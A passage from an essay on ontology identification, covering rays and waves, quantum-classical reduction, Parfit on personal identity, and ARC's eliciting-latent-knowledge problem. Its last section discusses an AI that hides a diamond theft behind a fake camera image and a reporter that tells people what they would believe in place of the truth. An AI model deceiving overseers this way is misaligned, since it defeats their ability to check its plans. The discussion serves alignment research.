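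The difference in distance between Young's two rays grows as α^(3/2), and the first fringe lies where this difference is about one wavelength λ, so the fringe spacing is proportional to λ^(2/3). Ray optics is roughly right from the first fringe outwards, and it gives a brightness proportional to 1/√α. Since α is proportional to λ^(2/3) at the first fringe, the peak intensity is proportional to λ^(−1/3). The University of Toronto's *WKB in dimension ≥ 2* gets the same powers directly from Airy's integral.

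If the wavelength became a thousand times shorter and the drop stayed the same, the peak would be ten times brighter and the fringes a hundred times narrower, so the peak would contain a tenth of its former share of the light. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the peak's brightness tends to infinity, as ray optics implies, even though the peak contains less and less of the light.

The same powers apply to any wave at a simple caustic, which mathematicians call a fold. *Probing Binary Lens Caustics with Gravitational Waves* (2025) finds them for gravitational waves bent by a pair of massive bodies. The zone where ray optics fails has a width proportional to λ^(2/3), which can be calculated before any wave arrives. More complicated caustics, such as the pointed one in a cup of tea, have different powers.

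### Whose concepts explain the bow?

The explanation above used rays to locate the edge of the bow and waves to explain the fringes. If the wavelength were zero, there would be no fringes, and if it were as large as the drop, there would be no recognisable bow. The physicist Michael Berry calls such effects "borderland phenomena". In *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry 2001), he points out that they don't belong to the older theory, yet they emerge only as one approaches it.

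In *Theories Between Theories*, Batterman went further and argued that singular limits, such as those of wave optics and quantum mechanics, call for "third theories" between the old theory and the new. He contrasted these with the limit that leads from relativity to Newtonian mechanics, which is regular. On his view, wave optics is the fundamental theory of light, but explaining the rainbow also requires the ray theory it replaced.

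Belot (2003), in *Whose Devil?*, objects that the mathematics of rays is definable within the mathematics of waves. A mathematician could study the wave equation without knowing that it describes light. She could work out what happens at short wavelengths, find the curves we call rays and the edge where they bunch up, and arrive at Airy's integral. If we then told her which quantity is the intensity of light and which conditions represent a cloud of drops in the sun, she would have explained the rainbow. She would have used the curves only as mathematics, without needing to be told that light travels along them.

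Batterman (2004), in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"*, accepts that the mathematician could do all this, but he thinks she still needs the concept of a ray. Solving the wave equation for one exact set of drops explains one rainbow, but not why rainbows in general have the same pattern, since every shower has drops of slightly different shapes. To explain that, we have to show that slightly changing a drop's shape leaves the form of the caustic (the lines of concentrated light leaving the drop) unchanged. Batterman says that anyone who connects the drop to its caustic is already using the language of ray optics.

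He adds that the wave equation breaks down when the wavelength is exactly zero, and that this breakdown still governs the pattern nearby. He compares the breakdown to a shock wave in a gas. Physicists who treat the gas as a continuous fluid have no equation for what happens inside the shock, but the shock determines how the flows on either side fit together. He denies that this makes rays real. They are an idealisation, but he thinks good explanations sometimes need one.

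With that concession, the disagreement is mostly about what counts as an explanation, and Belot seems right about what the world contains. For ontology identification, Belot's point means that a mapping exists, because rays can be defined from a machine's model that contains only waves. But one can define countless other things from the wave equation, and none of them has a label. Belot's mathematician singled out the curves we call rays because they appear when one studies short wavelengths. Someone searching a machine's model for "ray" would need to know to look at short wavelengths, and people know this from ray optics.

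### When one plus one isn't two

Quantum particles also behave as waves, with a wavelength equal to Planck's constant h divided by the particle's momentum. Classical mechanics should therefore appear when h is negligible, in the same way as ray optics appears when λ is. (Since h is a constant of nature, "h goes to zero" really means that h is small compared with a quantity of the same kind in the system, called its action.)

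Berry shows what goes wrong with two beams travelling in opposite directions, each with an intensity of 1. Classically, the total is 2 everywhere. In quantum mechanics, the intensity at position x is

I(x) = 4·cos²(2πx/λ)

which swings between 0 and 4. Making λ smaller doesn't bring these values any closer to 2. It only packs the swings closer together, so in Berry's words "1+1=2 is false, all the way to the classical limit".

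The value 2 appears only as an average. If the pattern jitters at random by a typical distance of s fringes, the remaining contrast between bright and dark is e^(−2π²s²), which is 82 per cent for a tenth of a fringe, 0.7 per cent for half a fringe and three parts in a billion for a whole one. The fringes get narrower closer to the limit, so a fixed amount of shaking covers more of them and the pattern becomes more fragile. For a one-gram marble moving at a metre per second, about five million billion fringes would fit across a proton, and no one could hold anything still enough to see them.

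### What decoherence explains

In most real cases, the shaking comes from the surroundings. If an object could be in either of two places, a photon that bounces off it leaves in a different state for each place, carrying away a record of the object's position. Measurements on the object alone then no longer show interference between the two possibilities. Physicists call this decoherence.

Berry's most striking example is Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. Small differences in its rotation grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 days. An isolated quantum system can't go on behaving chaotically, because h sets a limit to how fine the details of its motion can get. The action of Hyperion's rotation is about 10⁵⁸ times h, so one might expect that limit to be irrelevant for longer than the age of the universe. But the chaos reaches it after roughly

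100 days × ln(10⁵⁸) ≈ 37 years

If h were a thousand times smaller, the classical description would last less than two years longer. For a chaotic system, it is therefore meaningless to say that h is small enough for classical mechanics without specifying a length of time.

Astronomers expect Hyperion to keep tumbling chaotically because it isn't isolated. Berry estimated that a single photon of sunlight shifts the relevant phases by about 10¹¹ radians, although its energy is far too small to affect the tumbling. He calculated that this destroys the interference in about 10⁻⁵³ seconds, and a year later, in *Singular Limits* (Berry 2002), he gave a time of about 10⁻⁵⁰ seconds. He warned against taking the exact figure seriously, and it can hardly be literal, since photons reach Hyperion only about every 10⁻³⁰ seconds, but even that interval is short enough for his argument.

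Decoherence explains why we don't see interference between different positions of a moon, but not why we see the moon in only one position, because the combined quantum state of the moon and its surroundings still contains all of them. Physicists disagree about whether the other positions disappear, whether they are equally real, or whether the state was never a complete description.

There is also a dispute about where the system ends and the environment begins. The equations of quantum mechanics don't specify the boundary, and whether the two are entangled can depend on where it is placed. In a hydrogen atom drifting through empty space, for example, if the electron is the system and the proton its environment, they are strongly entangled, meaning that neither has a quantum state of its own. But if we divide the atom into the motion of its centre of mass and the relative motion of the electron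 and proton, these need not be entangled.

Forces depend on how far apart things are, so some ways of dividing the world into system and environment make prediction much easier than others. Counting a little of Hyperion's dust as environment instead of as part of the moon also changes nothing that anyone could measure. Critics' conclusion that the classical world depends on the observer's choice of division therefore seems exaggerated for a moon. But a machine that models everything as one quantum state would still have to find a suitable division before it could identify the moon.

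### Reduction one system at a time

Batterman took the singular limit to show that classical mechanics doesn't reduce to quantum mechanics, but Berry did not. Berry wrote that his argument "should not be misconstrued as antireductionist", and that the links between the sciences are subtle but real.

Rosaler (2015), in *"Formal" vs. "Empirical" Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction*, thinks the argument conflates two kinds of reduction. Formal reduction is a relation between two theories alone, and we can check mathematically whether it holds. Empirical reduction requires that the new theory describe a real system at least as well as the old one wherever the old one describes it well. Whether it does depends partly on facts about the world, because only experiments can show where the old theory works.

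Rosaler argues that a singular limit may block formal reduction but has little bearing on empirical reduction. Batterman's case relies on a method for building quantum waves out of families of classical paths. The method breaks down when the paths fold so often that their caustics lie closer together than a scale set by Planck's constant, h, as happens in chaotic motion. This shows that one method fails for isolated systems, but golf balls and moons are not isolated.

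Rosaler's alternative keeps h at its actual value and takes no limit. Decoherence splits the quantum state into branches that no longer interfere with each other. In each branch, the object is in a narrow wave packet, a wave concentrated around one position and one momentum. Rosaler maps the quantum model to the classical one by taking the packet's average position and momentum.

By Ehrenfest's theorem, a packet's average momentum changes at a rate equal to the average force across the packet. Newton's law uses the force at the average position. The mapping works as long as the packet stays so narrow that the force hardly varies across it, because the two forces are then nearly equal. An isolated one-gram marble whose position is uncertain by a thousandth of a millimetre would take about a trillion years to double that uncertainty, while an electron confined to the width of an atom and then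 released would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

The restriction to narrow packets matters for goals. Suppose a machine must keep a lamp in the middle of a corridor, and its designers have translated "position" as the quantum average. The machine could mount the lamp on a trolley that moves to the left or right end depending on whether an atom decays. If the chances are equal, the average position is exactly the middle, even though the lamp is at one end in every branch. The thermostat in the divided room had the same problem, with halves of the room in place of branches. Rosaler does not apply his exact condition to the version of quantum mechanics in which all branches are real, because there the classical position depends on one branch and not on the whole state.

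For Rosaler, reduction therefore holds between two models of one system, and an old theory reduces to a new one when this works for every system the old theory describes well. Sometimes a single derivation covers them all, as when Newton's theory accounts for Kepler's laws of planetary motion for every planet. Often each system needs its own derivation, as the weight on a spring and the charge in a ball did. Rosaler accepts that separate derivations don't explain why such different systems behave alike, but he treats that as a separate task. A machine that only has to preserve a goal doesn't need that explanation.

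### A goal stated in rays

Suppose a machine aims a laser through pieces of curved glass to make the light on a target as bright as possible. If it calculates brightness with rays, it gets infinity at every caustic. It then ranks a faint glimmer at the edge of the pattern equal to the best focus the glass can produce, and ranks both above a broad, strong beam that might heat the target more.

The old concept works over most of the pattern. A few fringe widths away from the caustic, the brightness from ray optics matches the wave calculation averaged over the fringes. For the millimetre raindrop, the region where the old concept fails is about one degree wide. The machine's designers can calculate the region's position and width from the wavelength and the shape of the glass, and tell the machine to use wave optics there.

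They have to do this before the machine starts work, however small the region is. Like the agent with the photograph of smiling faces, a maximiser would seek out the cases that its concept wrongly scores highest.

The repair is easy because brightness exists in both theories. It would be harder if the goal were to light the target only with rays that had passed through the upper half of the glass. Well away from the caustic, the designers can usually tell that light from the rest, but close to it the rays' paths differ by less than a wavelength, and there is no correct way to divide the light between them. The designers would have to ask why the upper half mattered and restate the goal in other terms.

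Someone who knew only ray optics could tell from the infinite value at 42° that the theory fails there, but would need the wavelength to work out how far the failure extends. Other failures give no such warning. Where two beams cross, ray optics predicts an unremarkable intensity of 2, while the true value may be 0 or 4. Hyperion's rotation, with an action of 10⁵⁸ times h, seemed safely classical until someone calculated how quickly chaos would make the classical description fail.

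## Persons, happiness and responsibility in a world made of parts

A model that describes human bodies as particles contains nothing labelled "person", "happiness" or "responsibility". Some people who learn this conclude that nothing they cared about is real. Arbital treats their distress as an ontology identification problem, because they can't find what they value in a world described as atoms.

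Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* sets out Yudkowsky's answer. If something we value turns out to consist of parts, we should by default go on valuing it, which means valuing those parts when they are arranged to form it. The principle is advice about what to value, and it doesn't predict how people will react.

### A species that values warmth

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world outside them to be warm, much as we want our friends to be happy, not merely seem happy. Scientists then suggest that heat is the disordered motion of molecules. One member pictures tiny colliding balls, feels no warmth at the thought and rejects the theory. The theory later turns out to be right.

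This person might despair because the universe apparently contains no heat, only particles that excite our nerves. Or they might reason that heat is the motion of the water's molecules, and that the water is as warm as it ever was. Their feelings still don't respond to the picture of colliding balls, so they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of moving molecules.

Both reactions are compatible with all the physics. The claim that "there is really no such thing as heat" adds to the physics a rule that only fundamental heat is worth having. The agent that cared only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon in effect followed the same rule. Nobody applies it to socks, because anyone can see how woven threads make a sock. It is harder to picture how molecules make heat, and harder still to picture how brain cells make happiness, but Arbital argues that the same reasoning should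 apply.

### Why consistency can't decide

Three agents could come out of this story:

| Agent | What it values | Does it want to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | warmth, but it doesn't know whether moving molecules count | yes, it wants to settle the question |
| Indifferent | nothing to do with warmth | no |
| Rescued | molecular motion, as much as it once valued warmth | no |

Suppose somebody offers the indifferent agent a pill that would make it value molecular motion. If it cares about music, it will refuse, because afterwards it would spend money on firewood that it could have spent on music. The rescued agent will refuse the opposite pill, because afterwards it would let its fires go out. Both agents have consistent preferences, so a desire for consistency gives the confused agent a reason to change, but no reason to become one of them rather than the other.

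Yudkowsky accepts this. His argument appeals to the confused agent, who still has feelings about warmth and may find it silly to end up valuing nothing. He thinks it may be lucky that people can't rewrite their own minds, because someone half persuaded that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings and can change their mind again. A machine able to delete the goal would have no such feelings left once it did, so its designers would have to build in the default beforehand.

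### Chillies, fires and chimpanzees

Molecular motion closely matches the old idea of warmth, so the species has little left to decide. But suppose it had also counted the "heat" of chillies as warmth. The mistake would be understandable, because capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, acts on a nerve receptor that also responds to temperatures above about 43 °C. The species now learns that chillies are no warmer than other vegetables.

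By default, the fire and the chilli both inherit the old value. But a village that must choose between firewood and chillies also needs a way to weigh molecular motion against capsaicin, and the old concept didn't include one. The villagers might instead decide that they no longer care about chillies now that they know the difference. Arbital says that in such cases it isn't immediately obvious what should inherit the value.

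"Person" causes the same difficulty. Healthy human adults have a whole set of mental abilities together, but once we describe persons by those abilities, we notice creatures that have only some of them. In Arbital's example, a chimpanzee can work out the means to an end and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than ours and no recursive language (the ability to put phrases inside phrases). Here are three ways of restating "person":

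| A person is anyone who | Healthy adult | Chimpanzee | Newborn baby | Adult who lost language in a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can plan steps towards a goal | yes | yes | no | yes |
| can use recursive language | yes | no | no | no |
| has a human brain | yes | no | yes | yes |

The definitions agree about every healthy adult, so tests on healthy adults can't show which one a machine has learned. The machine could have a complete model of a chimpanzee's brain and still need somebody to choose a definition, as it did for the isotopes of carbon. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that properties such as rationality come in degrees. A graded definition would avoid the yes-or-no choice, but a machine that added up the degrees might sacrifice one human to save a few chimpanzees.

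### Witches

Some concepts aren't worth recovering. A member of the warmth-loving species might have believed in caloric and concluded that this fluid was what made warmth good. After physicists dropped caloric, this person could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, and value that. Arbital suggests going back instead to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory.

People did something like this with witches. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives witches as a case where we can rightly say that there were never any such things, "only persecuted women". Europeans had blamed witches for illness, storms and dead cattle, and courts executed tens of thousands of people. From 1736, British law punished people for pretending to have magical powers rather than for witchcraft. People still want to protect their children and cattle, and they now use vaccines and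 vets to do it.

Suppose a machine's goal was to protect a village from witches, and then its model of the world improved. A search for the best match, like de Blanc's, always returns something, and for "witch" it would probably return the women the neighbours had accused. To avoid this, the machine would have to recognise that the concept depended on a factual mistake and find out what the villagers had wanted when they made that mistake.

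Going back a step can also lose too much. Many opponents of slavery believed that God had created all souls equal. An atheist who discarded every moral belief with a religious origin might discard equal rights too. Arbital contrasts this with the case of Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her theory never depended on a false belief about atoms, so she can keep it and say she owns a changing set of them. Yudkowsky leaves open which moral theories to keep.

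### Parfit's argument from below

Philosophers have argued in detail about whether to rescue personal identity, which means being the same person at different times. Parfit imagines a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars. Some people think he would wake up on Mars, and others think he would die.

Parfit believed that there are no souls and that a person's existence just consists in a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. If so, anyone who knows what happens to the body and the memories knows everything that happens. Whether to call the man on Mars "Parfit" is then a question about words, like whether to call some trees on a hill a copse. His argument has two premises:

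1. Personal identity just consists in other facts, which are facts about physical and psychological continuity.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can have rational or moral importance.

It follows that identity is not what matters. Parfit thought that what matters is mostly psychological connections, such as the memories and intentions that link one part of a life with another.

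One of Parfit's cases shows how much this could change. All the cells in Ann's brain have a defect that will kill her. Surgeons can replace her brain with a healthy copy a hundredth at a time, or they can take out all the old parts before putting in any new ones. Either way, the same new cells end up in the same places. On one common view, Ann survives the gradual method, as a ship survives the replacement of its planks, but not the other. Parfit answers that the order of removing and inserting can't matter in itself, so if Ann's ceasing to exist consists only in a difference in that order, her ceasing to exist doesn't matter either.

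A machine told to keep Ann alive has to choose between Parfit's view and the common one. Suppose each of the hundred operations has a 0.1 per cent risk of destroying her brain, which adds up to nearly 10 per cent, while replacing everything at once has a 1 per cent risk. A machine that used Parfit's view would replace everything at once, but one that used the common view would treat that as certain death.

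Parfit had another argument that doesn't need the premise about importance. He imagines that surgeons put each half of his brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with his memories. If only one half had survived, he would have been that patient. With two, he can't be both, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. But he is related to each of them as he would have been to a single survivor, so he has lost nothing that matters. This is persuasive about division, though one can accept it and still care about identity in ordinary lives, where nobody divides.

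### Johnston's argument from above

In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992), Mark Johnston rejected the premise about importance and proposed to argue from above. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, quotes him as saying that keeping the same brain is "not significant in itself" but has great derivative significance, because our continued existence requires it. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, illustrates the idea with a painting, which can be valuable in its own right even though its paint and canvas matter only because they make up the painting.

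Johnston also tried to show that Parfit's premise leads to an absurd result:

1. Suppose that a fact can matter only if the facts it consists in matter.
2. Suppose also that all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles.
3. Facts about particles don't matter in themselves.
4. Then nothing matters.

Johnston concluded that the first supposition is false. Rescuing the utility function is also an argument from above, since the species starts with the value of warmth and derives the value of the molecules from it. Someone arguing from below would conclude that colliding molecules don't matter in themselves, and would become the indifferent agent.

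Parfit replied that he meant his premise to cover only cases where the higher-level fact adds just a description. For example, someone who knows all about the trees and understands the word "copse" can work out that there is a copse. Similarly, a traveller who knows exactly how seasick they will feel on a crossing learns nothing more about the trip by hearing that the feeling counts as "pain". The premise doesn't cover the relation between a person and their particles, because someone who knew how every particle in the person's body moved, and understood our words, still couldn't work out all the important facts about the person.

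The dispute is therefore about which of Nagel's kinds of bridge law links personal identity to continuity. Parfit thought this link is a matter of how we use words, and that it is irrational to care about how we use words. If the link is factual, as it is for temperature, his restricted premise doesn't apply.

Johnston answered that we need evidence to know that persons consist in bodies and experiences. Parfit himself had said that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in something more. Hidalgo thinks Johnston's answer defeats Parfit's reply, but it seems too weak to do that. We also need evidence to know that no spirit lives in the copse, but for anyone who has that evidence, "copse" adds nothing to a list of the trees.

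A better objection, from Kowalczyk, is that all the facts about bodies and memories are compatible with there being no persons who last through time, and words can't bring persons into existence. He also shows that arguing from above can be quite natural. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre (philosophers' stock example, though doubtful as neuroscience). C-fibres lack the fatty coating that similar fibres have. Nobody thinks the coating matters in itself, but after such a discovery we would care a great deal about which fibres were firing.

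### Which concepts does the argument threaten?

Parfit's argument threatens happiness much less than identity. He imagines an injured creature, unlike any we know, that wriggles vigorously. He thinks that even if we knew all about its nerves and behaviour, whether it was in pain would be a real question with a true answer. A machine that looks for happiness or pain in a model of a brain may lack the right bridge law, and choosing a definition won't supply it. In Ann's case, by contrast, Parfit thinks we already know all the facts and only have to choose how to describe them.

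Responsibility is more vulnerable. Many people think we should blame someone only for a free choice. Parfit describes two views of freedom. On the first, a choice is free if it has the right kind of cause. On the second, it is free as long as nobody has discovered its causes. If we think that neither difference matters in itself, his argument implies that freedom can't matter either. Building the second view into a machine would be disastrous, because every improvement in the machine's model of the brain would reduce the number of choices it counted as free, and if it could explain everyone's choices, it would hold nobody responsible.

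Hidalgo defends a more radical position from Buddhist philosophy, in which persons are useful fictions. On this view, we should keep believing in persons because the belief leads people to save for retirement and discourages crime, but identity matters only as a means. Pain still matters in itself, because painfulness is one of the basic constituents of the world. This position avoids Johnston's absurd result but runs the same risk as the diamond agent discussed earlier. If painfulness turned out to have parts, a goal that counted only fundamental pain would ignore all pain.

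Redescribing something can also make it look less important than it is. Parfit wrote that his death would mean only that no later experiences were connected in certain ways to his present ones, and that when he described it this way, his death seemed to disappear. In *Survival by Redescription*, Hummel uses the argument above to reply that death could be bad whatever the value of the facts that make it up.

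### What people do when their ontology changes

*Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) begins with a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its model contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the resulting ontological crisis makes the robot crash.

People have learned particle physics without their values breaking down. Dai argues that this is because they never translated their values into the terms of physics. In everyday life they still use a model whose basic objects are the self, other people and "dumb matter", and in which pain is something like a label attached to a person. They use physics only for certain predictions. Dai calls this "rather clever", because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles are pain.

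A machine could copy this method by predicting with the new model and evaluating with the old one, but it would still need a map back to the old terms, as de Blanc's agent did. People can usually do without such a map because they recognise a friend by looking. A machine comparing plans worked out in terms of particles can't do this, because the outcomes it is comparing haven't happened yet.

Dai also expects the human method to fail if people can copy their minds or merge them into groups. "One person, one vote", for example, works only while everyone can count persons. Dai suspects that no translation will be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary moral rules, and says that nihilism deserves fairer consideration. One commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions, not too few. The examples of the chillies and the chimpanzee support this reply, but Dai's worry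 remains, because the choice among those solutions may still be arbitrary.

LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human case of such a crisis, and Pärnpuu uses the same example. Dai doubts that it is a severe one, since the world still contains people and matter and is much the same with one kind of thing removed. This seems right about the ontology, but removing that one thing could affect all of a person's goals if they all referred to God.

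### Is there anything like low speed?

Moral concepts work within a certain range of cases, just as Newton's mechanics works at low speeds. Parfit says that questions about identity have answers in nearly all actual cases. Johnston told the magazine The ORB that our rough criteria get us through "the ordinary range of cases". But a machine needs some quantity to measure before it can check whether a case is ordinary.

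One candidate is the share of a body's cells that surgeons replace at once with exact copies. At 0 per cent the patient clearly survives, and 100 per cent gives the same result as the machine that sends people to Mars. Newton's formula is measurably wrong at half the speed of light, but there is no similar error to calculate between 0 and 100 per cent here. Whatever share the surgeons replace, the person who wakes up will remember the patient's life and believe that they are the patient, so, as Parfit notes, nobody could discover a borderline by performing the operations.

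The share of psychological connections that a person has lost looks more promising. Suppose that each year people lose 10 per cent of the memories, intentions and traits that remain from a given date:

| Time since that date | Connections lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 10 years | 65% |
| 40 years | 99% |

Whether we go by identity or by these connections makes almost no difference to plans about tomorrow, but it can matter over decades. Kowalczyk describes a man who works hard in his twenties to save for a holiday. He can take one month off at 35 or two months at 45, but amnesia and changes of character around the age of 40 will weaken his connections with his youth. If identity matters, the longer holiday rewards his work better. Suppose instead that a holiday rewards him only in proportion to the connections that survive, and that 80 per cent of them last until 35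 and 30 per cent until 45. The short holiday is then worth 0.8 months and the long one 0.6.

These figures measure an error in the old concept only if connections are what matters. Someone who agrees with Johnston can say that the man of 45 is the person who did the work, so there is no error. Parfit also valued continuity, an overlapping chain of connections that can last after every original memory has gone. Physicists use relativity to measure Newton's error because relativity predicts better, but no prediction can show how much someone of 25 should care about being 65.

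Division has no small parameter, because a person has either one successor or two, with nothing in between. There are therefore no mild cases in which we could see the old concept of a person begin to fail.

One could measure responsibility by how much the prospect of blame would have changed what someone did. A shoplifter stops when a guard is watching, while a person having an epileptic seizure can't, so this measure sorts familiar cases well. It also fits Hidalgo's view that holding people responsible is useful because it gives them a reason to behave. But people who think wrongdoers deserve punishment would say it measures the wrong thing. And a machine that assigned blame only to improve behavior might frame an innocent person if that deterred more crime.

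When Parfit wrote, nearly all the cases outside the ordinary range were imaginary. Now one trained model can hold thousands of conversations at once. If such a model were ever a person, a machine told to treat all persons equally would have to decide whether to count it as one person or thousands. In *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, Kulveit (2025) argues that AI systems don't need the human idea of a separate self but may adopt it anyway because people shape them to resemble humans.

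## Asking a machine whether the diamond is still in the vault

Facts settle whether a diamond is in a vault, even if they alone may never settle whether the man on Mars is Parfit. Yet a machine could predict the diamond's theft in detail and still answer that the diamond is safe. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, described this problem in 2021 and call it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is information inside a machine that its outputs don't reveal.

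In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and motors. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI searches for the actions that score best. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

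The search may find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the same trick used by the agent with the photograph of smiling faces. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so information about the theft must be somewhere in its calculations. If people could ask for that information, they could reject the plan without understanding how it works.

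ARC has no formal definition of what a predictor "knows". As a rule of thumb, the predictor knows where the diamond is if something in its computation reliably tracks the diamond and its predictions are accurate for that reason.

### Two reporters with the same score

ARC would add a reporter, a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as clumsy thefts, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about harder cases.

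For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. A person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could produce either of two reporters:

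- The direct translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and looks up which of the person's options they belong to.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person would believe after watching it.

| What happens | Footage shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | diamond | yes | yes |
| clumsy theft | empty pedestal | no | no |
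| theft behind a perfect picture | diamond | no | yes |

People can't label cases like the one in the bottom row correctly, so the training data can't include them. The two reporters get the same score on all other cases.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because they lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 videos and a trick fools them in five, the translator is marked wrong for five answers and the simulator for none. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a chatbot that has learned to say whatever its questioner believes and that answers yes to this question.

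### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a conceivable case in which it would produce a bad reporter. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that works for any machine.

Suppose the builder has one person secretly operate the vault and try to fool the others, and uses the operator's answers as labels. Say people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that copied this observer would be penalized for its wrong answer. But a reporter that copied a more thorough observer, who checked all 100 flaws, would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

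The builder could have AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something, such as how proteins fold, may take much less compute than training one that can also explain it. If compute is limited, the predictor could stay ahead of human understanding.

As a last resort, people could adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, even if no one can explain it. But that net may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People using it could predict every pixel of the footage and still be unable to label anything else. This is the hardest part of ELK, and ARC calls it "ontology identification".

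Christiano and colleagues think a machine that represents the world only as atoms is a good example but an unlikely one. They worry more about a "messy" mismatch, in which the machine's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may have no short explanations. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of ELK's remaining difficulty.

### Why the detour through images fails

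When two ontologies have little in common, images look like a convenient bridge, because both models can predict what a camera will show. One could take any state of the machine's model, generate the footage and ask what a person would infer from it. That would translate every concept at once without a dictionary. If s′ is a state of the machine's model and O′(s′) is its footage, the translation is

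P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

which is the probability a person would give to each state s of their own model after seeing that footage.

Suppose that before watching, a person thinks the diamond is 99 per cent likely to be safe, 0.99 per cent likely to have been stolen visibly and 0.01 per cent likely to have been stolen behind a perfect picture. Footage of a diamond rules out the visible theft, so the probability that it is safe rises to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.0001), or 99.99 per cent. The detour through footage gives this answer even if the machine assigns a probability of 100 per cent to the diamond being gone. The person's model can represent the hidden theft, but converting the machine's state into footage removes the information that it happened.

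The detour also gives strange answers near such cases. If the picture has a small visible tear, the answer jumps from "safe" to "stolen", although the diamond is absent either way. Looking for a translation without such jumps requires knowing which states of the machine's model are close to each other, and closeness is hard to define in an unfamiliar ontology.

### The pointers problem

The detour would be good enough for someone who cared only about footage, but *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why people care about more than that. What they value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, such as a friend's happiness. They care about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, people can hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even though they will never find out.

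In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a remote country, but people notice it only if the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocide to go unreported. It could instead describe its planned actions and ask people to rank those, but nobody can work out all the consequences, and people's models of the world may not include some of the actions, just as a premodern thinker's would not have included genetic engineering.

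As in any ontological crisis, these variables may be missing from the AI's better model. The pointers problem is to find out what they correspond to in the world, if anything. "Tree" corresponds to something, because studying one tree teaches you about others, whatever model you started with. Wentworth's later work on natural latents develops this idea. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, so it is unclear what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

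One reader replied that no general rule for matching models should settle such cases, because people have preferences about how to translate their own concepts. The reader suggested that the AI should learn which revisions people would endorse. This seems right for ghosts, as it did for witches. But it doesn't solve the problem of the vault, because people can't sensibly endorse a plan without a truthful account of what it does.

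### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the two reporters can't be told apart by their answers, it might be possible to tell them apart by how they work internally. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a penalty to the training score that would be larger for the human simulator.

A penalty for complexity favors the translator only while its definitions of a person's concepts are simpler than the person's whole model of the world, which the simulator has to contain. That model has a fixed size, but the definitions may get longer as the predictor improves. Counting the people in a room takes a more complex rule if the predictor describes the room in molecules, and a still more complex one if it uses quantum fields.

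A penalty for computing time is harder to defeat. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to start from the footage. Still, if the translator has to read a large share of 10¹³ variables, imitating a person may be quicker.

One could also penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation to answer. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at noon and the fake picture tears at one o'clock. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out what happens at noon, but the simulator must wait to see whether any clue reaches the camera. The breaker replies with a thief who tampers with the camera in the morning and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has worked out whether the thief takes it, so the dishonest answer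 is available first.

People could also compare answers across cases. If a reporter announces a theft when the picture is torn but denies a nearly identical theft when it isn't, the inconsistency shows that the reporter is unreliable. A bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent, but Christiano and colleagues call their own argument for this far from watertight. For each of the penalties, they could imagine a case where it failed. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case was possible.

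### Asking why things look the same

ARC limits the problem to questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was going on. The report has a useful way of handling some cases where the machine's ontology is very different from ours, which this limit may seem to exclude.

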